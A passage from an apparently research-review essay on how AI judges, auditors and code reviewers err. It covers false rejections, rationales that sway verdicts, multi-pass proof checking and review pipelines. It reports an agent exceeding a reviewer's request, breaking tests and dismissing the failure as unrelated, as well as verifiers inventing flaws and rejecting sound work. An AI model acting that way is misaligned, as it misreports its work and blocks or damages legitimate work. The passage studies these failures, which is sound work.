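Showing reasoning and a verdict together helped most when the checker was right, but the harm when it was wrong cancelled the gain. Only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for another display that leaves the choice to the reader. Seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

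The display that had worked best was no longer the best in a later round with the same pool of people. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A display that suits new reviewers may therefore need retesting once they have had some practice.

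In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted problems, from duplicated code to faulty logic. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review written by GPT-4. For the rest, they received a list of every planted problem and believed a model had written it.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it reported. They also concentrated on the parts of the code it flagged, whereas developers working alone commented on widely varying parts. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. Even the complete list of problems saved no time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

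The experiment did not compare findings with and without explanations, so the findings alone may have drawn the reviewers' attention. It shows that a person who starts from a model's review is not an independent second reviewer. Developers may still like working this way. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried one tool that reviewed the code upfront and another that they could question as they went. They generally preferred reviews led by the AI, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

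### Models that read a claim of having checked

A model can also receive another model's account of its work. To test how such an account affects an audit, Chen and colleagues gave five models the same recommendations with more or less elaborate claims to have checked them. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The auditor sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. Le Sel meets all three criteria. Chateau West is too expensive, and one excerpt complains about an $80 meal there.

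The recommendation came in four versions:

1. No account of how the assistant chose.
2. A four-step summary.
3. A longer account that goes through the criteria one by one and declares each satisfied.
4. The same account with an added claim to have re-examined one criterion. When the recommendation is wrong, this is the criterion it fails.

Some excerpts had a label naming the restaurant, and others did not. The auditors knew the assistant was sometimes wrong, and they had instructions to check its claims against the evidence.

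The false claims of checking did not fool them. They rejected between 99% and 100% of the wrong recommendations at every level. But three of the five also rejected many more of the correct ones. These are their false rejection rates, from no account to the most elaborate one:

| Auditor | Unlabelled excerpts | Labelled excerpts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
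| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

With unlabelled excerpts, the other two auditors, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, showed no reliable trend. Their false rejection rates went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Across all five auditors, each step up multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44, which would turn a rate of 39% into about 48%. Labelling the excerpts multiplied the odds by 0.34.

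The auditors' reasons suggest why the labels helped. In about 60% of their false rejections without labels, the auditors said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This complaint disappeared once labels were added. In about half of the remaining false rejections, they treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it. In the rest, they cited supposed evidence against the restaurant.

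Chen and colleagues argue that the account's claims of checking, not its length, caused the rise, because the longest version was no worse than the one before it. This is weak evidence, since the longest version adds only one step. A stronger test would include an equally long account that claims no checking. Chen and colleagues also report that d′ stayed roughly level, but the near-perfect catch rate makes this uncertain.

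Qwen3-Next, the worst-affected model, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so its stated confidence was no help in spotting these errors. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong, so users could at least send its low-confidence verdicts to a person.

The extra rejections caught very few additional errors. With unlabelled excerpts, adding the detailed account cut false acceptances from 1.4% to zero but raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. If half the recommendations are wrong, this trade-off is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. If 5% are wrong, it has to be about 285 times as bad.

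### Judges shown the reasoning behind an answer

An earlier study seems to show the opposite. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers to 500 short factual questions, with and without the chain of thought that had produced each answer. The judges had no documents to consult and could not write any reasoning of their own. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

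When Qwen3-8B judged answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, seeing the reasoning raised the share it accepted from 63.8% to 93.6%, although only 35.6% were correct. Tu and colleagues give errors as shares of all answers. The table converts them into the error rates used here, from judging the answer alone to judging it with the reasoning:

| Judge | Author of the answers | False acceptances | False rejections |
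| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 57.1% → 90.7% | 24.2% → 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 30.5% → 28.6% | 11.2% → 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 28.6% → 7.6% | 9.5% → 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.2% → 87.3% | 6.0% → 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% → 63.1% | 8.2% → 22.4% |

Qwen3-8B became far more lenient, with no measurable loss in its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude became much stricter when it read the small Qwen model's reasoning. It caught more wrong answers but also rejected nearly half of the right ones.

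Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, did more damage. GPT-4o's d′ fell from about 2.5 to 0.7 and Claude's from about 2.6 to 0.4. A change of threshold alone cannot explain these drops. Both models had been good at recognising DeepSeek's wrong answers before they saw the reasoning behind them. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong.

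Claude's figures need some caution. Judging answers alone, it accepted 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers but only 12% of Qwen3-32B's, even though Qwen3-32B was right more often. The study does not explain this. GPT-4o's results are steadier. After it saw the reasoning, its acceptance rate fell by 3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, rose by 5 to 7 points for the two larger Qwen models, and rose by 39 points for DeepSeek.

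Tu and colleagues also changed the reasoning without changing the answer. They put four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains. GPT-4o's acceptance rate as a judge fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. The same statements at the end of the chain lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%. The judges were therefore partly rating how well the reasoning read, which is a poor guide to whether a short factual answer is right.

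### Why the two studies disagree

The reader's strength alone cannot explain the difference. In the restaurant audits, the strongest models hardly changed and the others became stricter. On the factual questions, the weaker judges became more lenient, while the stronger ones became either stricter or more lenient depending on whose reasoning they read.

The evidence available to the judges explains more of the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues always showed the auditor a review that exposed the error, so an auditor reading a false claim that the restaurant was cheap could also see a complaint about an $80 meal. Tu and colleagues' judges could check the reasoning only against their own memory. A judge who does not know the answer can mistake a fluent argument for evidence, which would explain why false acceptances rose in Tu and colleagues' study but not in Chen and colleagues'.

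But visible evidence helps only if it is easy to use. In the tests by Moon and colleagues, the judges could see the whole program, yet the comment "correct code" still made them accept more faulty programs. A reader can spot a complaint about price in one reading, but has to work out what the code does to find a bug. An audit of subtle defects may therefore be more like the factual questions than the restaurant task.

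The restaurant accounts also differ from chains of thought in content. They assert that each criterion is satisfied but add no facts, so a longer one gives a suspicious auditor more claims to check and no evidence to confirm them with. A chain of thought contains names, dates and intermediate steps that can fill a gap in the judge's knowledge, even though some of them are invented. Chen and colleagues also told their auditors to verify claims and warned them about mistakes, while Tu and colleagues only asked whether the judge was sure.

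No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. The most useful next experiment would repeat the restaurant audits without the review that exposes the error. If the auditors then accepted more wrong recommendations as the account grew longer, the presence or absence of such evidence would explain much of the disagreement.

### Passing a rationale on

Both model studies concern accounts written by the model that did the work, and these accounts always favor acceptance. Neither study tests a second auditor that reads the first auditor's rationale, which may favor rejection. The results are still a good reason to give a second auditor the requirement, the work and the evidence, and have it reach a verdict before it sees anyone else's argument. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest removing or shortening the worker's account before an audit. Each piece of evidence should be labelled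 with what it concerns, which in code review means the file, the function and the version.

A person deciding whether a finding is real needs enough information to check it. In code, the closest equivalent to the quotations in Jain and colleagues' study is the line concerned, the sentence of the requirement it supposedly breaks and an input that should fail. The reader can see the model's verdict, confidence and argument after forming a view. For a risky change, the reviewer should also read the code before seeing any findings, because the findings will steer their attention.

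Withholding the argument lowers readers' accuracy when the model is usually right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the model's answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong. By those figures, the explanation improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. A strong auditor may easily exceed that rate across all its verdicts but be right far less often on its rejections, most of which can be false when defects are rare. The threshold would differ for developers reading about code, but a team can measure its own by showing some reviewers the argument and others only the evidence.

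The full chain of thought is best kept for investigating a disputed verdict. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in long chains found them repetitive and hard to follow, and used web searches and their own knowledge to check individual steps. A developer who has already confirmed a defect can use a short explanation of its cause to help fix it, since the verdict no longer depends on how persuasive the explanation is.

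## Checking findings before acting on them

A broad search for problems does less harm if a later step removes the false findings before anyone acts on them. An audit can therefore run in two stages, first looking for anything that might be wrong and then testing each finding separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and the broad search flags 48 of them along with 300 sound ones. Only about one in seven flagged changes is defective. If the second stage confirms 95% of the real findings and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 46 defective changes and 30 sound ones are rejected, so about three in five rejections are justified.

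A second check works only if it relies on something better than another opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares ways to decide which warnings to drop from a static analyser, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. In the paper's own method, a language model writes code that reconstructs the context of a warning, and the analyser then decides whether to drop it. Methods that let the model decide often removed more false alarms, but with every model they also removed confirmed bugs. When the paper's method was changed to let the model decide, it removed no more false alarms and lost some confirmed bugs.

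The auditing model can make the second stage easier by supplying evidence with each finding. Jin and Chen suggest that a rationale should cite the exact clause of the requirement that the code violates and give a concrete input and output that show the failure. They also suggest prompts that separate a "possible risk" from a "confirmed violation". They did not test these instructions.

### Running the proposed repair

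Jin and Chen did test a way to check rejections by running code. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter uses the repair that a model writes under the Full prompt, the one that had raised false rejections most consistently:

1. The model audits the code under the Full prompt. If it answers yes, the code passes and the filter does nothing.
2. If the model answers no and supplies a repair, the filter runs the original and the repair on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement.
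3. The results decide the final verdict, as in the table below.

| Case | Original code | Repair | Final verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent | Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept, because the repair was unnecessary |
| Both fail | Fails | Fails | Go back to the collection's own tests and ask the model again, showing it the failed tests, for up to two rounds. Keep the rejection if this settles nothing |
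| Over-repair | Passes | Fails | Accept, because the repair broke working code |
| Successful repair | Fails | Passes | Reject |

For example, the earlier function that counts words of four or more letters correctly tests `len(w) >= 4`. Suppose a model rejects it for supposedly leaving out four-letter words and changes the test to `len(w) > 3`. Both versions return the same count for every list, so the filter accepts the original. If the model instead changes the test to `len(w) > 4`, the repair returns 0 for ["tree", "tree", "oak"], where the right answer is 2. The repair therefore fails, and the filter again accepts the original.

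Suppose the model wrongly claims that repeated words should count only once, and its repaired code returns 1 for the same list. A test that expects 2 would show that the repair is wrong. But GPT-4o may have misread the requirement in the same way and written a test that expects 1. If no other test contains a repeated word, the original code fails, the repair passes, and the correct original is still rejected.

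The filter can also undo a correct rejection. If the original function had the defective condition `len(w) > 4`, a model might rightly reject the function and change `>` to `>=`. Any test with a four-letter word would confirm the rejection. If no test had one, both versions would pass with the same outputs, and the filter would accept the defective function.

These are the averages for Jin and Chen's five models, before and after the filter:

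| Collection | False rejections | False acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

False rejections fell for every model in every collection. Jin and Chen attribute the larger rise in false acceptances on QuixBugs to its shallow tests. Gemini's false acceptances fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval and from 11.1% to 10.2% on MBPP. The filter cannot have caused this, because it can only turn a rejection into an acceptance. The two sets of figures must therefore differ in something besides the filter, perhaps because they come from separate runs.

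A reviewer who has reference tests hardly needs the model's verdict. The correct programs in this experiment are the collections' own solutions, so running the collections' tests and ignoring the model should accept nearly all of them, whereas the filter rejects 16% to 29%. Running the tests on every program would also catch many of the defective programs that the model accepted, because the filter never runs those programs. Most of the remaining false rejections probably come from GPT-4o's extra tests, some of which may expect the wrong output. A team without reference tests would have to rely on tests like these, and the results don't show how well they work on their own.

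Comparing the original with the repair can still help such a team, because if they find an input on which the outputs differ, they can replace a vague complaint with a specific question. Someone who knows the requirement can say whether ["tree", "tree", "oak"] should give 2 or 1 without reading either version. If a thorough search finds no such input, the repair was probably unnecessary.

### A second check on written findings

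A proof written in ordinary language has no outputs to test, so the second stage has to be another reading. One such reading, called meta-verification, checks only whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check proofs.

They began with a verifier that analyses a proof and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If the verifier's score is s′ and the expert's is s, the verifier's reward was

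R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format checks that the reply has the required form. The reward depends on the score and ignores the problems listed in the analysis. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason therefore earns as much as one that finds the real flaw. Nothing in this reward teaches it to stop inventing problems in flawed proofs.

Shao and colleagues then had experts rate the quality of the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, R_meta. For a proof with a fatal flaw, and assuming that the meta-verifier judges correctly, the rewards change like this:

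| Verifier's analysis | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the real flaw, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no flaw, scores the proof 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this gain, so part of it may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

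Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea separately in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They trained one verifier with a reward for correct verdicts alone and another with a reward that also covered the rationale, which a judge model compared with an expert's notes. The broader reward lowered false acceptances from 32.7% to 27.9% and left false rejections almost unchanged, at 34.5% and 33.9%. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most.

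A team that cannot train a model can still use the second check in an audit. Shao and colleagues describe a procedure that they used to label new proofs:

1. Run n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, run m meta-verifications, and count the analysis as valid only if most of them confirm the problem.
3. Look at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, give the proof that score.
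4. If no reported problem survives, give the proof a score of 1. In all other cases, discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. They argue that it works because checking a reported problem is easier than finding one.

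Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a similar check from prompts alone. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students that requires full proofs. In their pipeline, a model acting as the solver writes a solution, and a verifier writes a "bug report" that sorts problems into critical errors and gaps in justification. The prompt forbids the verifier from correcting anything. An optional step then reviews each item and deletes the mistaken ones before the solver revises its work. If the solver disagrees with an item, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.

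The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Each model scored between 21% and 38% when it only chose the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang did not measure the review step separately, so its share of the gain is unknown. They report from long use that the verifier seldom missed a critical error but sometimes flagged "gaps" that were barely more than trivial.

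### False rejections by current proof checkers

Kong and colleagues measured how often stronger models make such complaints. Their test has 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics, up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Experts judged each proof and distinguished fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. These are the error rates of five of the models in July 2026, with d′ and c calculated from them:

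| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 1.43 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 1.49 | 1.05 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude were about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, but GPT-5.5 applied a much stricter threshold. Kong and colleagues classified 95 of its false rejections and found that 94 were over-strict, because the model had treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. Strong models therefore still over-correct, though accepting bad proofs was the more common problem in this test.

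GPT-5.5 also sometimes rejected invalid proofs for poor reasons. It rejected 73.3% of them, but rejected only 55.1% with an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections would therefore have failed a check of the explanation.

Some apparent false rejections may be correct. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, read the reasons that models gave for rejecting olympiad solutions that human graders had marked as fully correct:

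| Model | Critical error that graders had missed | Minor error | Mistaken objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the stronger models, nearly half or more of the "false" rejections exposed serious errors in the proofs, but nearly all of those from the small Qwen model were mistaken.

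### Requiring several clean passes

Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. Shao and colleagues end their search for proofs of the hardest problems early only when a proof passes 64 checks. Requiring repeated passes suits a search for subtle errors, because one run may miss an error that another finds.

Let a be the false rejection rate of one run and b its false acceptance rate. If k runs are independent and the work has to pass all of them, the rates become

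- false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − a)^k
- false acceptance rate = b^k

More passes therefore reduce one error and increase the other. Kong and colleagues' final verifier, tested on the 94 proofs, shows how far real runs are from independent:

| | One pass | Five passes, if independent | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid proofs rejected | 18.6% | 64.3% | 80.7% | 20.6% |
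| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | 0.06% | 0.0008% | 15.0% |

The extra passes rejected hardly any additional valid proofs, but they still accepted 15% of the invalid ones. If the passes had been independent, they would have rejected four in five valid proofs and accepted almost no invalid ones.

The runs are not independent because they share a model, a prompt and a proof. Each proof has its own probability q of passing a single run, and the share that pass all k runs is the average of q^k. If half the proofs always pass and half never do, the pass rate is 50% after one run and after eight. If every proof has a 50% chance of passing each run, independent of the other runs, the rate falls to 0.4% after eight. The valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test were close to the first case, since the verifier objected to much the same ones every time. With more runs, the verifier caught about a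 third of the invalid proofs it had mistakenly accepted, but it kept missing the errors in the rest.

Requiring more passes mainly makes the threshold stricter. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that under this rule an extra run can add a reported error but never remove one. In Kong and colleagues' test, c fell from 0.08 to −0.11. d′ rose from 1.63 to 1.86, but with so few proofs that rise could easily be due to chance.

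Huang, Tang and colleagues reduced the overlap between runs by giving them different parts of the proof. The model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if any check finds a flaw. On 300 olympiad solutions, this cut GPT-5-mini's false acceptances from about 32% to 16% but raised its false rejections from 8% to 14%. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks of the whole proof made almost no difference, because a flaw found in only one run out of five is outvoted.

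Many agents can also agree on a false finding. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a security review of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that involved more than 80 agents. Ten agents assigned to check one finding all confirmed a flaw that would have let an attacker learn secrets from the library's responses. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. All the others had made the same false assumption about how the decryption worked.

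Agents also unanimously dismissed a real overflow in lcms2, a library that handles colours in images, because they thought triggering it would take a file of at least 174 MB. An agent told to look for other ways to trigger it did so with a 4.8 KB file, and the flaw later received an official vulnerability number.

Agarwal's later procedure has agents try to disprove each finding. Some see the claim but not the argument for it, and one comes from a different family of models. A finding should go to the developers only after a practical test or other outside confirmation. Over the whole project, these steps eliminated about 79% of 171 candidate flaws. Agarwal does not measure how many real flaws the procedure discarded, or how much each step contributed.

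A practical test needs checking too. One of Agarwal's demonstrations for another library, wolfSSL, seemed to confirm a leak but had only detected a value it calculated itself. The test has to run the real code and fail for the reason stated in the finding.

### Choices in deployed code review

OpenAI found the same trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). For training and testing, the researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

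Longer critiques contained more real bugs and also more invented ones and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues therefore generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

quality score + length setting × number of passages criticised

A higher length setting favours critiques that raise more problems, and a team can adjust it without retraining the model. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and often deleted some, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false bugs.

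By December 2025, OpenAI was using a successor to review every proposed change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted somewhat more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. The cost comparison described earlier applies to a whole prompt. Theirs applies to a single comment, which is worth showing if

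P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real finding saves 60 minutes, any finding takes 10 minutes to check, and a false one wastes another 5. A finding is then worth showing if it has more than a 23% chance of being correct. For a typo in someone's private notes, the saving is so small that even a correct finding may not be worth the time.

Here too, the wording of the prompt changes the trade-off between finding real problems and raising false alarms. In a talk about the same system, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes how GPT-5 finds more real problems but raises many false alarms when asked for every possible issue, and finds fewer real problems with fewer false alarms when asked only for serious bugs that the developer would want to fix. When GPT-5 could access the whole codebase and run code, it caught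 more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the lines that had changed, which suggests that it was better at telling real problems from false ones.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures do not measure how many comments are correct, since an author can act on a false finding or ignore a real one. In the talk, Trębacz recalls dismissing a comment as wrong, then discovering after an hour of investigation that it was right.

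Both sources also warn that developers may begin to treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe. This mistake is more harmful when the reviewer leaves out some possible problems to avoid false alarms.

### False alarms from missing context

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* shows how a finding can look sound until someone reads the surrounding code. The coding agent Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel could stop early without releasing memory. The function does not release the memory itself, but when it fails, the code that called it runs a clean-up routine that does. A reviewer would need to trace the code past the end of the function and into its caller to see that the warning is wrong.

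The study attributes 14.6% of 5,896 false alarms from language models and conventional tools to missing context from other functions or files. It attributes another 63.3% to misjudging what a piece of code does, such as treating a harmless variable as a pointer that might be empty. More context would therefore not remove most false alarms, although it matters more for some tools, such as Claude Code, where missing context accounted for 20 of 103 false alarms.

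The study also compares how much two agents investigated before issuing a warning. Codex made about 32 tool calls, such as opening or searching a file, for each warning, and 9 of its 44 warnings were false. Claude Code made about 21 calls per warning, and 103 of its 131 were false. This fits the idea that checking a suspicion before reporting it prevents false warnings. But the agents ran on different models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers used Codex to label the warnings, including its own. They checked a sample by hand and found the labels 94% accurate, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

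Context can also help agents miss fewer problems. When the researchers told the agents which functions in each project reserve and release memory, Codex found 90% of the known memory leaks in a test and Claude Code found 96%, both substantially more than without this information. Giving an agent a list of the project's conventions may therefore improve an audit more than asking for a longer explanation.

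### When another agent acts on the findings

Acting on a correct finding can still cause damage. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, tested a pipeline in which one agent writes a bug fix, another reviews it and a third responds to the review. The reviewer examined 15 changes that had already passed every test and raised issues with 8 of them. Six of these comments reasonably asked for more tests. After the third agent responded, one of the working changes no longer passed.

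Such damage usually occurred because the agent did more than the reviewer asked. In one case, a reviewer requested tests for a fix to how a program reads colours. Claude Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, and when an existing test then failed, Claude dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

Longer explanations made this worse for Claude Sonnet, the weaker agent. Imbue gave the agents either full review comments with detailed reasoning or short summaries. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines with the full comments and 19 with the summaries, while Claude Opus changed 11 and 9. In the most extreme case, the full comments led Sonnet to restructure eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 of 17 to 8. With the summary, it changed four lines and broke nothing.

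Imbue's remedy was to let the agent skip any issue it was not confident it could fix safely. Imbue tried several wordings of this instruction, and all of them removed Sonnet's worst failures but made little difference to Opus. Most of these runs did not change the test score, and the pipeline's average score did not change significantly, so the evidence concerns rare but serious failures.

An agent may also accept a false finding. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a benchmark in which someone wrongly blames an agent for an error, separates three decisions: whether the agent accepts the blame, whether it acts on the evidence, and whether it carries out the damaging change. A pipeline can place a check at each point. It can require a failing test before the agent edits anything, limit the edit to the code named in the finding, and undo the edit if a previously passing test fails.

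### Choosing a procedure

The right procedure depends on what happens after the verdict. A blocking gate stops a change until someone resolves the finding, an advisory review leaves the decision to a developer, and a high-stakes search looks for flaws that could do serious harm if missed. None of these studies compares complete procedures, so the table is a judgement based on their separate results, and a team should test its choice on its own labelled work. If reliable tests exist, the team should run them on everything first, including work the model would accept.

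| Use | Prompt | Evidence for each finding | Error to watch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking gate | Check the work against each stated requirement. Reject only for a confirmed violation, and allow for there being none. Leave any repair to a separate request. | The requirement clause and a counterexample that fails when someone runs it. If nothing can run, a step-by-step trace that a separate check confirms. | False rejections, because each one stops sound work |
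| Advisory review | Report only serious problems that the author would want to fix. Give the model the whole project and its conventions. | The requirement clause or project rule, the line concerned, and a counterexample or a trace that includes the calling code. Label anything unproven as a possible risk. | False findings that waste developers' time, and false acceptances by developers who trust a clean review |
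| High-stakes search | List every possible flaw, using several runs that cover different parts of the work. Then have fresh runs try to disprove each finding. | The requirement or security rule, a counterexample that works against the real system, and a full trace from input to failure. Send serious findings that no test can settle to an expert. | False acceptances, including real flaws that the second stage dismisses |
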